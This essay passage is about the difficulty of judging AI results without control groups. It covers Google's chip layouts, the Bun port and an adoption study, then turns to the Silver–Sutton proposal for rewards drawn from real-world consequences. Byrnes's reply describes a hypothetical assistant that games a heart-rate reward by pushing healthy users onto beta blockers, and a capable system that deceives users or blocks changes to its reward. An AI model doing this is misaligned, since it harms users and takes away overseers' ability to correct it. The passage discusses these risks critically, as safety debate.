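Two steps of the check are in dispute. One is whether the stand-in measures track the final ones, which anyone with enough computing power can test on public designs. The other is the comparison with rival methods, which depends on how much training and tuning each method received. Outsiders cannot rerun that comparison on Google's own chips because the designs are secret. The chips Google manufactured show that the learner's layouts work, but they can't show that the human layouts would have been worse, since Google did not build the same chips with those.

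### Successes without a control group

The missing human chips illustrate a general difficulty with records from real use. A single case can show that something is possible, as the Bun port does for a translation of that size, or that a check has gaps, as the 19 regressions do for Bun's tests. But like a published proof, it can't show how often such projects succeed.

It also doesn't show which part of the project was responsible. Sumner had a large test suite, a strict compiler, AI reviewers, a new model and his own five years of experience with the code. To find out how much the tests contributed, someone would have to repeat the port with a weaker suite and keep everything else the same. Sumner estimated that the port cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, so a repeat is unlikely.

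Larger studies help only partly. In one, He and colleagues could compare developers with one another, but each developer had chosen when to start using AI. Their estimate of the average effect of adopting it ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. They also tried to measure the effect of each new model release. As a control, they tested a fictitious release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effects of everything else that was changing at the company.

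### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn from the real world anyway, because systems limited to human judgements cannot discover ideas that the judges fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from what happens after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. A person's opinion can also count if it is about a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than a guess made from reading the recipe. Under their proposal, the user would say in general terms what matters, and a learned function would choose and combine measurements to produce a reward. The function could change if the user was unhappy with the results.

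Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that nobody knows how to choose the reward. In Go, a designer can write down the rules for winning, and a program that pursues a win without limit does no harm. But pursuing a measurement from everyday life without limit can do harm. Resting heart rate, for example, tends to fall as people get fitter, but drugs called beta blockers also lower it. An assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rate could earn its reward by persuading healthy people to take these drugs, even if the heart monitor was perfectly accurate.

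Silver and Sutton answer that users would complain and the reward would adapt. Companies already deal with many faulty measures this way, and it can work when mistakes are small and show up quickly. Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable system could learn to influence the complaints too, by deceiving users or preventing them from changing the reward, so he thinks feedback would fail when people needed it most.

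They disagree about whether people will still be able to correct the reward once a system is much more capable than they are. Current products can't settle this, because their users can still switch them off. Even without deception, the proposal has a timing problem, because a consequence can only be measured after the action, while an override needs a check that runs before any serious harm. The delay may be months for an exam result, or decades for the effect of a change in diet on the heart. A health assistant would therefore have to learn from early stand-ins such as blood pressure, and somebody would first have to establish that these predict what patients care about.
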